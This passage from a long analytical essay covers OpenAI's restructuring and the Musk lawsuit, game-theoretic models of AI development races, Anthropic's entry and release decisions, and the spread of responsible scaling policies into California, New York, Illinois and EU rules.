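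Critics still found many gaps. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes the nonprofit as only nominally in control and reports experts' worries about misuse of charitable tax exemptions. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried to do so once, in November 2023, and the result supports his conclusion.

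The two boards have nearly the same members, which is the weakest point of the arrangement. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, who can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. OpenAI agreed that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise their own decisions. In practice, they also decide which questions count as safety questions, and therefore when they must ignore the shareholders.

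Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that OpenAI also dropped "safely" from its mission when it restructured. The legal terms cover safety in some detail, so the omission probably matters less than the headline suggests, but the mission is the one thing the directors must consider when safety is at stake.

Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft will have access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel verifies. The nonprofit's board could previously end Microsoft's access by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. The new agreement removed this power, which was one of the few threats the board could make against OpenAI's largest supplier.

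### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had paid for into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

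On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed, according to Swift and Miller (2026) in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. Schrager reports in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* that the verdict arrived while Musk's expert was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

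Under the verdict form, jurors were to stop once they found that the claims had been filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, rightly warns against reading the result as a court's approval of OpenAI's conversion. Musk said he would appeal. The case's competition claims were still open in August, though the judge doubted them because competition in AI is so fierce. Musk's companies have a separate competition lawsuit against OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) gives the trial date as 15 March 2027.

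The lawsuit has so far been useful mainly for the evidence it made public, including Altman's 2015 email about Google and Sutskever's testimony about his memo and the talks with Anthropic. In a private note from 2017, Brockman worried that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then created a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had taken such passages out of context and that Musk had agreed on the need for a for-profit company. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI made the same defence at the trial, saying Musk had known of the plans all along. OpenAI had already published emails in which Musk demanded a majority of the shares and told the others that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it.

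*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) concludes that the case hurt both sides. For the question of influence, the emails are most useful as evidence of what the founders believed before they were rich. They did worry about one company or one person controlling AGI, but each side also feared the other's control, and that fear shaped OpenAI as much as any plan for safety.

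### The defence that only large capital could serve the mission

OpenAI has argued since 2018 that its mission requires a great deal of money. In its charter, it anticipated needing "substantial resources", and it says that its best safety work has come from its most capable models. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the board's chair, adds that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society against the risks of AI, which is more than a donor-funded laboratory could have offered.

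The sums OpenAI has raised support part of the argument. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. That is more than 900 times what the nonprofit had collected in donations. In June OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Musk's emails also support the defence, because he had said that charity could not pay for the work years before he accused OpenAI of abandoning it. Investors in 2024 and 2025 made some of their money conditional on a new structure, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the old one and stayed at the frontier.

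All this shows that a frontier developer needs capital, but whether OpenAI needed to be one to fulfil its mission depends on what Google and others would have done without it. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so such models would have arrived anyway. Before ChatGPT, though, Google had been slower to release its chatbots to the public. OpenAI set out both to keep Google from controlling AI and to make AI developers more careful. It did give Google competition, but it is much less clear that the competition made anyone more careful.

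### Companies founded by people who left

OpenAI's disputes over safety have repeatedly ended with the dissatisfied side leaving to start a competitor. Dario Amodei's group left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each departure added a competing developer and removed people who might have argued for caution inside OpenAI. By November 2023, many of the employees most likely to side with a cautious board had been at Anthropic for nearly three years.

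In June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said that the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing until it had built one, so that commercial pressure could not distract it. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Google supplied its chips.

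Under the plan, Sutskever does not have to serve customers, but he still has investors, who will eventually want a return, and competitors. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to work for Meta. Avoiding products also reduces the company's influence in the meantime, because rivals cannot copy safety practices they have never seen and governments have little reason to consult a company that releases nothing.

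In November 2025 Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he might change the plan. Superintelligence could take longer than he had hoped, and he now thought people needed to see powerful AI at work before they would take it seriously. OpenAI has long given a similar reason for releasing its models in stages.

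## Anthropic's entry and the speed of the race

Anthropic was the first large company to come out of OpenAI's disputes over safety, and its history is the best evidence on whether a careful newcomer makes a race safer or only faster. Its founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, his sister Daniela, and several GPT-3 researchers, including Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Sam McCandlish. They left after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives. Some of their early money came from people who shared their worries. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, notes a $500 million investment from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

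The departing researchers knew in detail how OpenAI trained its models, and OpenAI kept the models, most of the staff and Microsoft's money. The number of laboratories able to build large language models of this kind therefore rose from one to two.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

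A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible and still win. If it chooses safety s, the rival can beat it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, since it has to make up for weaker capability with fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what the rival thinks of that outcome. The rival therefore undercuts the leader whenever

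s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of at most s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is how much its rival minds losing. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety. The leader can therefore be more cautious when its lead is larger or its rival minds losing less.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when teams' capabilities are random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every team has an e of 1, their formula gives a two-in-three chance of disaster with two teams and a three-in-four chance with three. Extra teams can lower the danger, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

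The paper's main advice on the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Splitting a team would help only in special cases, and the two halves would have to forget each other's capabilities. Anthropic's founders instead split an existing team, and they remembered a great deal about its capabilities.

### Adding a careful entrant

The numbers in this example are invented, and the paper itself gives every team the same e. Team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B has 0.6. B's e is 0.8, so A can maintain a safety level of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Then a third team, C, enters.

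| Situation | Rival that sets the limit | Lead (Δ) | Rival's e | Leader's highest safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads, no entrant | B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C enters at 0.9 and badly wants to win | C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| C enters at 0.9 and cares little who wins | C and B equally | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C enters at 1.1 and takes the lead | A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

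An entrant that stays behind and does not mind losing does neither harm nor good here, but a small improvement could make it harmful. If the friendly C improved from 0.9 to 0.95, A's limit would fall to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

The last row matters most for a safety-motivated developer. Once C leads, the limit depends on how much A minds losing rather than on C's own good intentions. C would need a capability of 1.4 to be as safe as A was before C arrived, and 1.8 to be completely safe.

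C can also ask whether it should have entered at all. If it stays out, A wins with a safety of 0.5, which a C with an e of 0.2 values at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it enters and leads, it wins with a safety of 0.125, which it values at 0.125, so it should have stayed out. A selfish C with an e of 0.8 values staying out at only 0.1, so it gains by entering. In this example, the people who care most about a safe outcome have the best reason not to join.

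Entry looks much better if C replaces a team instead of increasing the number of teams. If C had taken B's place at 0.6, with an e of 0.4, A could have maintained complete safety. OpenAI's charter offered another solution by promising to stop competing with a careful project, which amounts to an e of zero toward that project.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not include time, so it can show that a race becomes less careful but not that it ends sooner. Safety only slows a team down, and no team can discover and share a way to take precautions with less loss of speed, which is much of what Anthropic hoped to do. The model covers a single race with one winner. In it, customers do not prefer safer products, governments do not intervene, and teams cannot see a rival slow down and do the same.

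Several economists have since relaxed some of these assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, added time. Each laboratory in his model gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan assumes, following a forecasting group's scenario, that three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. In the model, a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. Neither figure is a prediction, and the direction of the results is more useful. Adding laboratories makes each of them race harder, provided the industry's total danger at a given level of research effort does not depend on how many there are. If every laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, but total risk still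 rises in the cases Gan calculated. When only one laboratory adopts the cautious pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit of a common rule is lost.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route: when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. The paper lists entry by a cautious public laboratory among the policies that can help in some circumstances. However, Anthropic has shareholders, which makes it harder for the company to accept losing the race than it would be for a public laboratory.

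*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers the most hopeful result. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Both lose everything if AI gets too far ahead of safety and disaster follows. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other, because restraint benefits a firm only if its rival reciprocates. In one numerical example, a leader slows down to let its rival catch up, but the rival never slows. The leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, compared with the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

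The newer result also contradicts the older paper's warning about information. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a large lead before anyone notices. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can react to each other, which explains the difference. Real companies can react too, so the newer result is probably the better guide. It suggests that keeping a strong model secret makes restraint harder to sustain, even when the motive is caution.

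Worries about safety can also give a company a reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players, each deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI before the other does. A player that believes it is the safer of the two has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety the player perceives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost 100, and the player thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%. The premium is then 100 × 0.1 = 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the AI had no commercial value. If the player's estimates are right, going first may be the lesser evil. But both players can believe they are the safer one, and then the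 more they fear a catastrophe, the faster each will go.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. Players made more unsafe moves after their opponent had made one, and those who had fallen behind made them more often than those who were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis after the study's planned hypotheses had failed. For example, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that overtaking a rival makes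 the rival more reckless.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally avoided publishing its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. Both decisions were costly for a young company that needed customers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the public race began. By then, Anthropic had held back a comparable kind of product for roughly half a year. It opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. A few days earlier, Anthropic had explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By that reasoning, releasing Claude would have been harmful while it was far ahead of publicly available models, but became acceptable once others had caught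 up.

This is the clearest case of Anthropic giving something up to avoid speeding up the race. The delay was some months at most, and perhaps less, because OpenAI was free to go ahead, much as the rival does in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's existence brought forward the kind of release that its restraint was meant to delay. OpenAI already had the underlying model and was preparing GPT-4, so it would probably have released a popular chatbot within months anyway.

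In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei defended Anthropic's record. He said it had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, and that Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He also said Anthropic should work on models reasonably close to the state of the art, but should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other companies'.

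### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version as better than competitors' models on most of the common tests. This dismayed some of the company's supporters, who had understood that Anthropic would stay near the frontier but not push it forward. They wanted to know when this had changed.

The evidence that Anthropic had promised this is mostly second-hand. One commentator who had discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022 clearly remembered that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only its second-best and wait for someone else to move first. A major donor to safety work reportedly had the same understanding. But an employee who had looked into the company's strategy before joining said he had never had that impression. He had understood only that Anthropic would think carefully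 about releases and advance capabilities when safety research needed it. Nobody produced a written promise. The limits Anthropic published in its September 2023 scaling policy concerned safeguards and did not forbid it to lead.

Anthropic had meanwhile told investors something quite different. In a pitch that leaked in 2023, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The company's defenders pointed out that a company can train the best model without releasing it, and that "anyone" might mean new entrants and not OpenAI. That reading is possible but strained, because Anthropic was using the pitch to raise a very large amount of money.

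Claude 3 advanced the frontier only slightly, if at all. It came out a year after GPT-4 and, except on one test of difficult science questions, did little better than the original GPT-4 and worse than OpenAI's newer version. The critics had a stronger complaint about Anthropic's candour. Engineers had joined the company and donors had supported it partly because they thought it would not race. Anthropic benefited from that belief and did not correct it. It probably broke no explicit promise, but the people who felt misled had good reason to.

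The question no longer matters in practice. By 2026 Anthropic had frontier-scale computing power and a higher valuation than OpenAI, and it was clearly not following a step behind.

### The charge that safety advocates sped up AI

Landau-Taylor makes the broadest version of the charge, that people who feared AI did more than anyone to hasten it. Peter Thiel donated to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to such work, also invested early in DeepMind. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI and got a seat on its board. From 2015 effective altruists invited the heads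 of AI laboratories to recruit at their conferences, and turned against the practice only in 2022.

Landau-Taylor adds that the danger was obvious at the time. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether warning people about powerful AI might inspire them to build it. Both agreed that this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk. He objects that these people brought about what they said they feared. He does not himself support slowing AI down, and he sees no good reason to expect AGI soon.

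A narrower charge concerns Anthropic's founders, whom a detailed critique from within the safety community calls "moderate accelerationists". The charge rests mostly on their work at OpenAI, where Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, he argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that it would have a lead and could use the time for safety. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, when leading university groups were happy to have ten. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. The critique also blames the founders for publishing their scaling laws paper in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper later that year, which showed competitors that bigger models would work.

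Amodei wanted a large lead (Δ in the 2013 model). That is a sensible aim, but publishing the results gave away part of the lead, and the founders took more of it with them when they left. The critique includes a guess that OpenAI's existence brought forward something like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and argues that the people around Amodei removed most of the obstacles to building it. It also acknowledges that its analysis is one-sided.

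### How close the others were

The usual reply is that someone else would soon have done the same thing. The dates support this better for the models than for the products.

Other companies were scaling up language models before GPT-3, so the critique is wrong to suggest that only Amodei's group was doing so in earnest. Google published a model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in October 2019, when GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. But GPT-3 had 175 billion, about ten times as many as Microsoft's model, and nobody else seems to have been about to attempt that. OpenAI's lead in size lasted about a year, until Huawei announced a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021. DeepMind published one with 280 billion that December.

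But these followers had seen GPT-3, so their speed does not show how fast they would have moved without it. Hao reports that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, wanted to pool its computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an open-ended project. Without OpenAI, the large models would probably have arrived a year or two later. A public chatbot might have taken even longer, because the companies best able to build one did not want to release it.

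It is less clear how much of this delay should count against the safety advocates. Thiel worried that AI would come too slowly, so the safety movement's fears hardly explain his investment in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was almost a quarter of the donations to OpenAI's nonprofit, but Microsoft's first investment was more than thirty times as large. Sutskever and Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model, would have wanted to scale up language models anyway. The advocates' ideas and recruits probably mattered more than their money. The advocates persuaded talented people that AI was the most important thing to work on, and many of those people joined the frontier laboratories.

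The founding of Anthropic probably affected the pace of AI less, at least at first, than its founders' earlier work at OpenAI. For its first three years, Anthropic's public releases mostly followed those of other companies, though it may have influenced when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its defenders say it also drew money away from less careful companies. Some of Google's investment in Anthropic might otherwise have gone to Google's own models, but there is little sign that OpenAI found it harder to raise money.

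The effect has grown since 2024, as Anthropic has become a serious rival to OpenAI and Google. It now resembles C in the last row of the table, a company at the front whose competitors badly want to beat it. A developer in that position cannot make the race much safer just by restraining itself. It has to change something that is fixed in the model, for instance by finding easier ways to make AI safe or by getting its rivals to adopt the same precautions.

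## Which of Anthropic's safety practices rivals and lawmakers adopted

Anthropic (2023) published the first scaling policy on 19 September 2023. The policy's spread is the best test of the company's hope for a race to the top. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had such a policy. Three American states have since passed laws that require similar policies, and a European code does too. But the American laws leave out the pledge to pause, which made Anthropic's policy demanding.

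### Where the idea came from

The framework for scaling policies came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and much of the thinking behind it came from the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* credits both, along with emerging government policy.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, lists five parts of such a policy. The developer names the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue, specifies the protections that would contain them, and describes tests that would catch them early. It also promises to pause if the protections are not ready, and lets outsiders check that it follows the policy. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to block such help before releasing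 the model. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, before building more models like it.

METR expected voluntary promises to be too weak on their own and saw them as practice for regulation. It also worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an exception. A developer could continue if its rivals had become too dangerous and nothing else had worked, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had such a clause, and OpenAI added one to its policy in April 2025.

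METR noted that a California senator and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, were already discussing responsible scaling in 2023. Anthropic welcomed Britain's support for the idea in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government. In October 2023 the government published its own list of good practices. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with that list and called the policy a commendable first step that fell short on several important practices.

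### What other companies copied

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess their models for severe risks and publish policies for managing them. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies shared, including tests for dangerous abilities and conditions for stopping development or deployment.

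METR's updated edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers all twelve policies. Eleven include measures to protect the model's weights, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The policies of Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere lack conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy deals mainly with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, rather than the catastrophes METR had in mind. xAI's policy commits the company to very little, because it sets out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

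METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed in Seoul but had published no safety policy, including France's Mistral AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu. The race to the top has therefore worked best among large American companies, which share customers, recruits and regulators with Anthropic.

The quality of the policies also varies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two other ratings. The Midas Project, which tracks the Seoul promises, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or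 worse. SaferAI, which scores risk management, gave no company more than 34%. Anthropic does well in these comparisons, though the raters reward the kind of published commitment it helped make standard. The December index also came out before Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026.

Rivals can copy Anthropic's retreats as well as its precautions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), note that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and fear that some will use its withdrawal of the pledge as an excuse to weaken their own. But in the new policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

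### From company policy to law

Lawmakers kept the published policy but removed many of the ways to enforce it.

| Rule | What it has in common with scaling policies | What drafters removed or softened |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Risk levels set in advance, including one the model has not reached; no release if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Developers can skip outside evaluation if a similar model is safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator |
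| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | A published framework with danger thresholds and safeguards, which the developer must follow | Independent audits; public disclosure of risks from models used internally; a maximum fine of $10 million, now $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | A published framework, with reports of serious incidents | Independent audits; protection for whistleblowers; a ban on releasing high-risk models |
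| Illinois's SB 315 (signed July 2026) | A published framework, with independent audits every year from 2028 | Auditors check only whether the company follows its own framework |

Companies can voluntarily follow the European code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers more models than the state laws do and more kinds of harm, including threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

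In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency, and SB 53 followed. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* (2025) describes SB 53 as a weaker sequel.

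Even then, lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). SB 53 requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks and then to do what it said, but it sets no safety standard. The developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking a commitment but cannot stop it from weakening that commitment. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a breach of its scaling policy alone might not break the law.

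Industry pressure had more effect in New York, where the audit requirement quietly disappeared during months of negotiations in which companies had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Illinois kept its audits although several trade groups opposed them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that a company could do everything in its framework, pass its audit and still release something risky (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

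Much still depends on the companies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in widely used software. CSIS notes that this fitted the Seoul promises, but that no authority could have forced Anthropic to restrict access. An earlier version of New York's law would have prohibited developers from releasing high-risk models in the state.

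### How much credit Anthropic deserves

In a research blog post published by the think tank GovAI, Williams and Freund call the companies' policies a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The people behind the California law were less specific about Anthropic. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025) that his bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, credited "major tech companies" and the governor's experts.

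CSIS describes the process as coevolution, in which the same small group of experts, campaigners and companies worked on several sets of rules at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, then chaired one of the working groups that wrote the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the California experts' report. Most of the state laws took their computing threshold from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California group's three leaders, has since agreed to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Because the appointment came after his report, it isn't evidence that Anthropic shaped it, but it will make the company's influence on the next set of rules harder to separate from that of supposedly independent advisers.

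Without Anthropic, METR would have offered its framework to other developers, and Britain would still have pressed companies to explain how they would handle dangerous models. OpenAI would probably have published a similar policy within a few months. By publishing early, Anthropic gave other developers a working example and made it harder for them to claim that such a policy was impractical. This probably led them to adopt policies months sooner and influenced details such as safeguards that increase with a model's abilities. The case that the laws depended on Anthropic is much weaker.

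Illinois may be the exception. Trade groups told legislators that audits were unworkable without national standards, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that would be audited, supported the bill. Their support must have weakened the objection, though legislators might have kept the audits without it.

### Anthropic's political work

Anthropic helped to soften SB 1047, the most ambitious AI safety bill in the country, and then gave it lukewarm support. In July 2024 it offered its support only if legislators made major changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

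In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defends that caution by citing Anthropic's experience with its own scaling policy. He says that with a rigid list of requirements, rules that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A legislature cannot rewrite a law as quickly as a company can rewrite its policy. This is a reasonable argument against detailed early legislation, although it also favours leaving decisions to companies.

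Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It said the law would formalise what it and other developers already did, and would stop them from cutting back on disclosure to compete. It also asked for more detailed disclosures and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Supporting the bill required little of Anthropic because it already followed the rules, but it was the only frontier developer the Assembly committee named among the bill's supporters.

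Anthropic would prefer a single national law to different laws in each state, but it opposes blocking state laws while Congress does nothing. In June 2025 Amodei wrote a newspaper article against a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. A few weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. The vote had many causes, and opposition from state governments and child safety groups probably mattered more than his article.

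In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million, a large donation for a company of its kind, to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. A rival political group, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million from backers who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic published a draft law along these lines and promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals. Unlike SB 53, such a law could cost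 Anthropic sales, and the company may find it harder to support once a regulator wants to block one of its models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage, often at the expense of smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

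Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic would gain nothing by hurting start-ups because they are among its most important customers. Before the bill passed, Anthropic had told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that it liked the distinction between large and small companies because it did not want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

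Anthropic has the stronger argument on SB 53. The law mostly requires documents that the largest developers already produce, and a start-up with $10 million in revenue does not have to write a safety framework. Legislators also exempted more companies than Anthropic had suggested two months earlier, when it offered $100 million in revenue as a possible cut-off. The charge would be stronger against the June 2026 proposal, because compulsory testing costs money and could delay a newcomer's first product. Amodei would limit the tests to models above a computing threshold and wants safeguards against political favouritism. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the tests, but a small group of approved testers could still become dependent on the few large developers that pay them.

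There is better evidence that the industry as a whole weakened the rules. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while moderate ones that matched existing practice became law. California and New York dropped audit requirements from their bills after industry opposition. Anthropic took part in that opposition over SB 1047, but later backed audit requirements in Illinois that several trade groups opposed.

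### Ngo's argument and the reaction in Washington

Sacks's attack resembles a prediction that Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a year earlier. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), he argues that people worried about AI tend to act in ways that increase their power. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, and favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants. He thinks gaining power looks sensible to them because they believe that disaster is close and that others will act too late, and he does not accuse them of selfishness.

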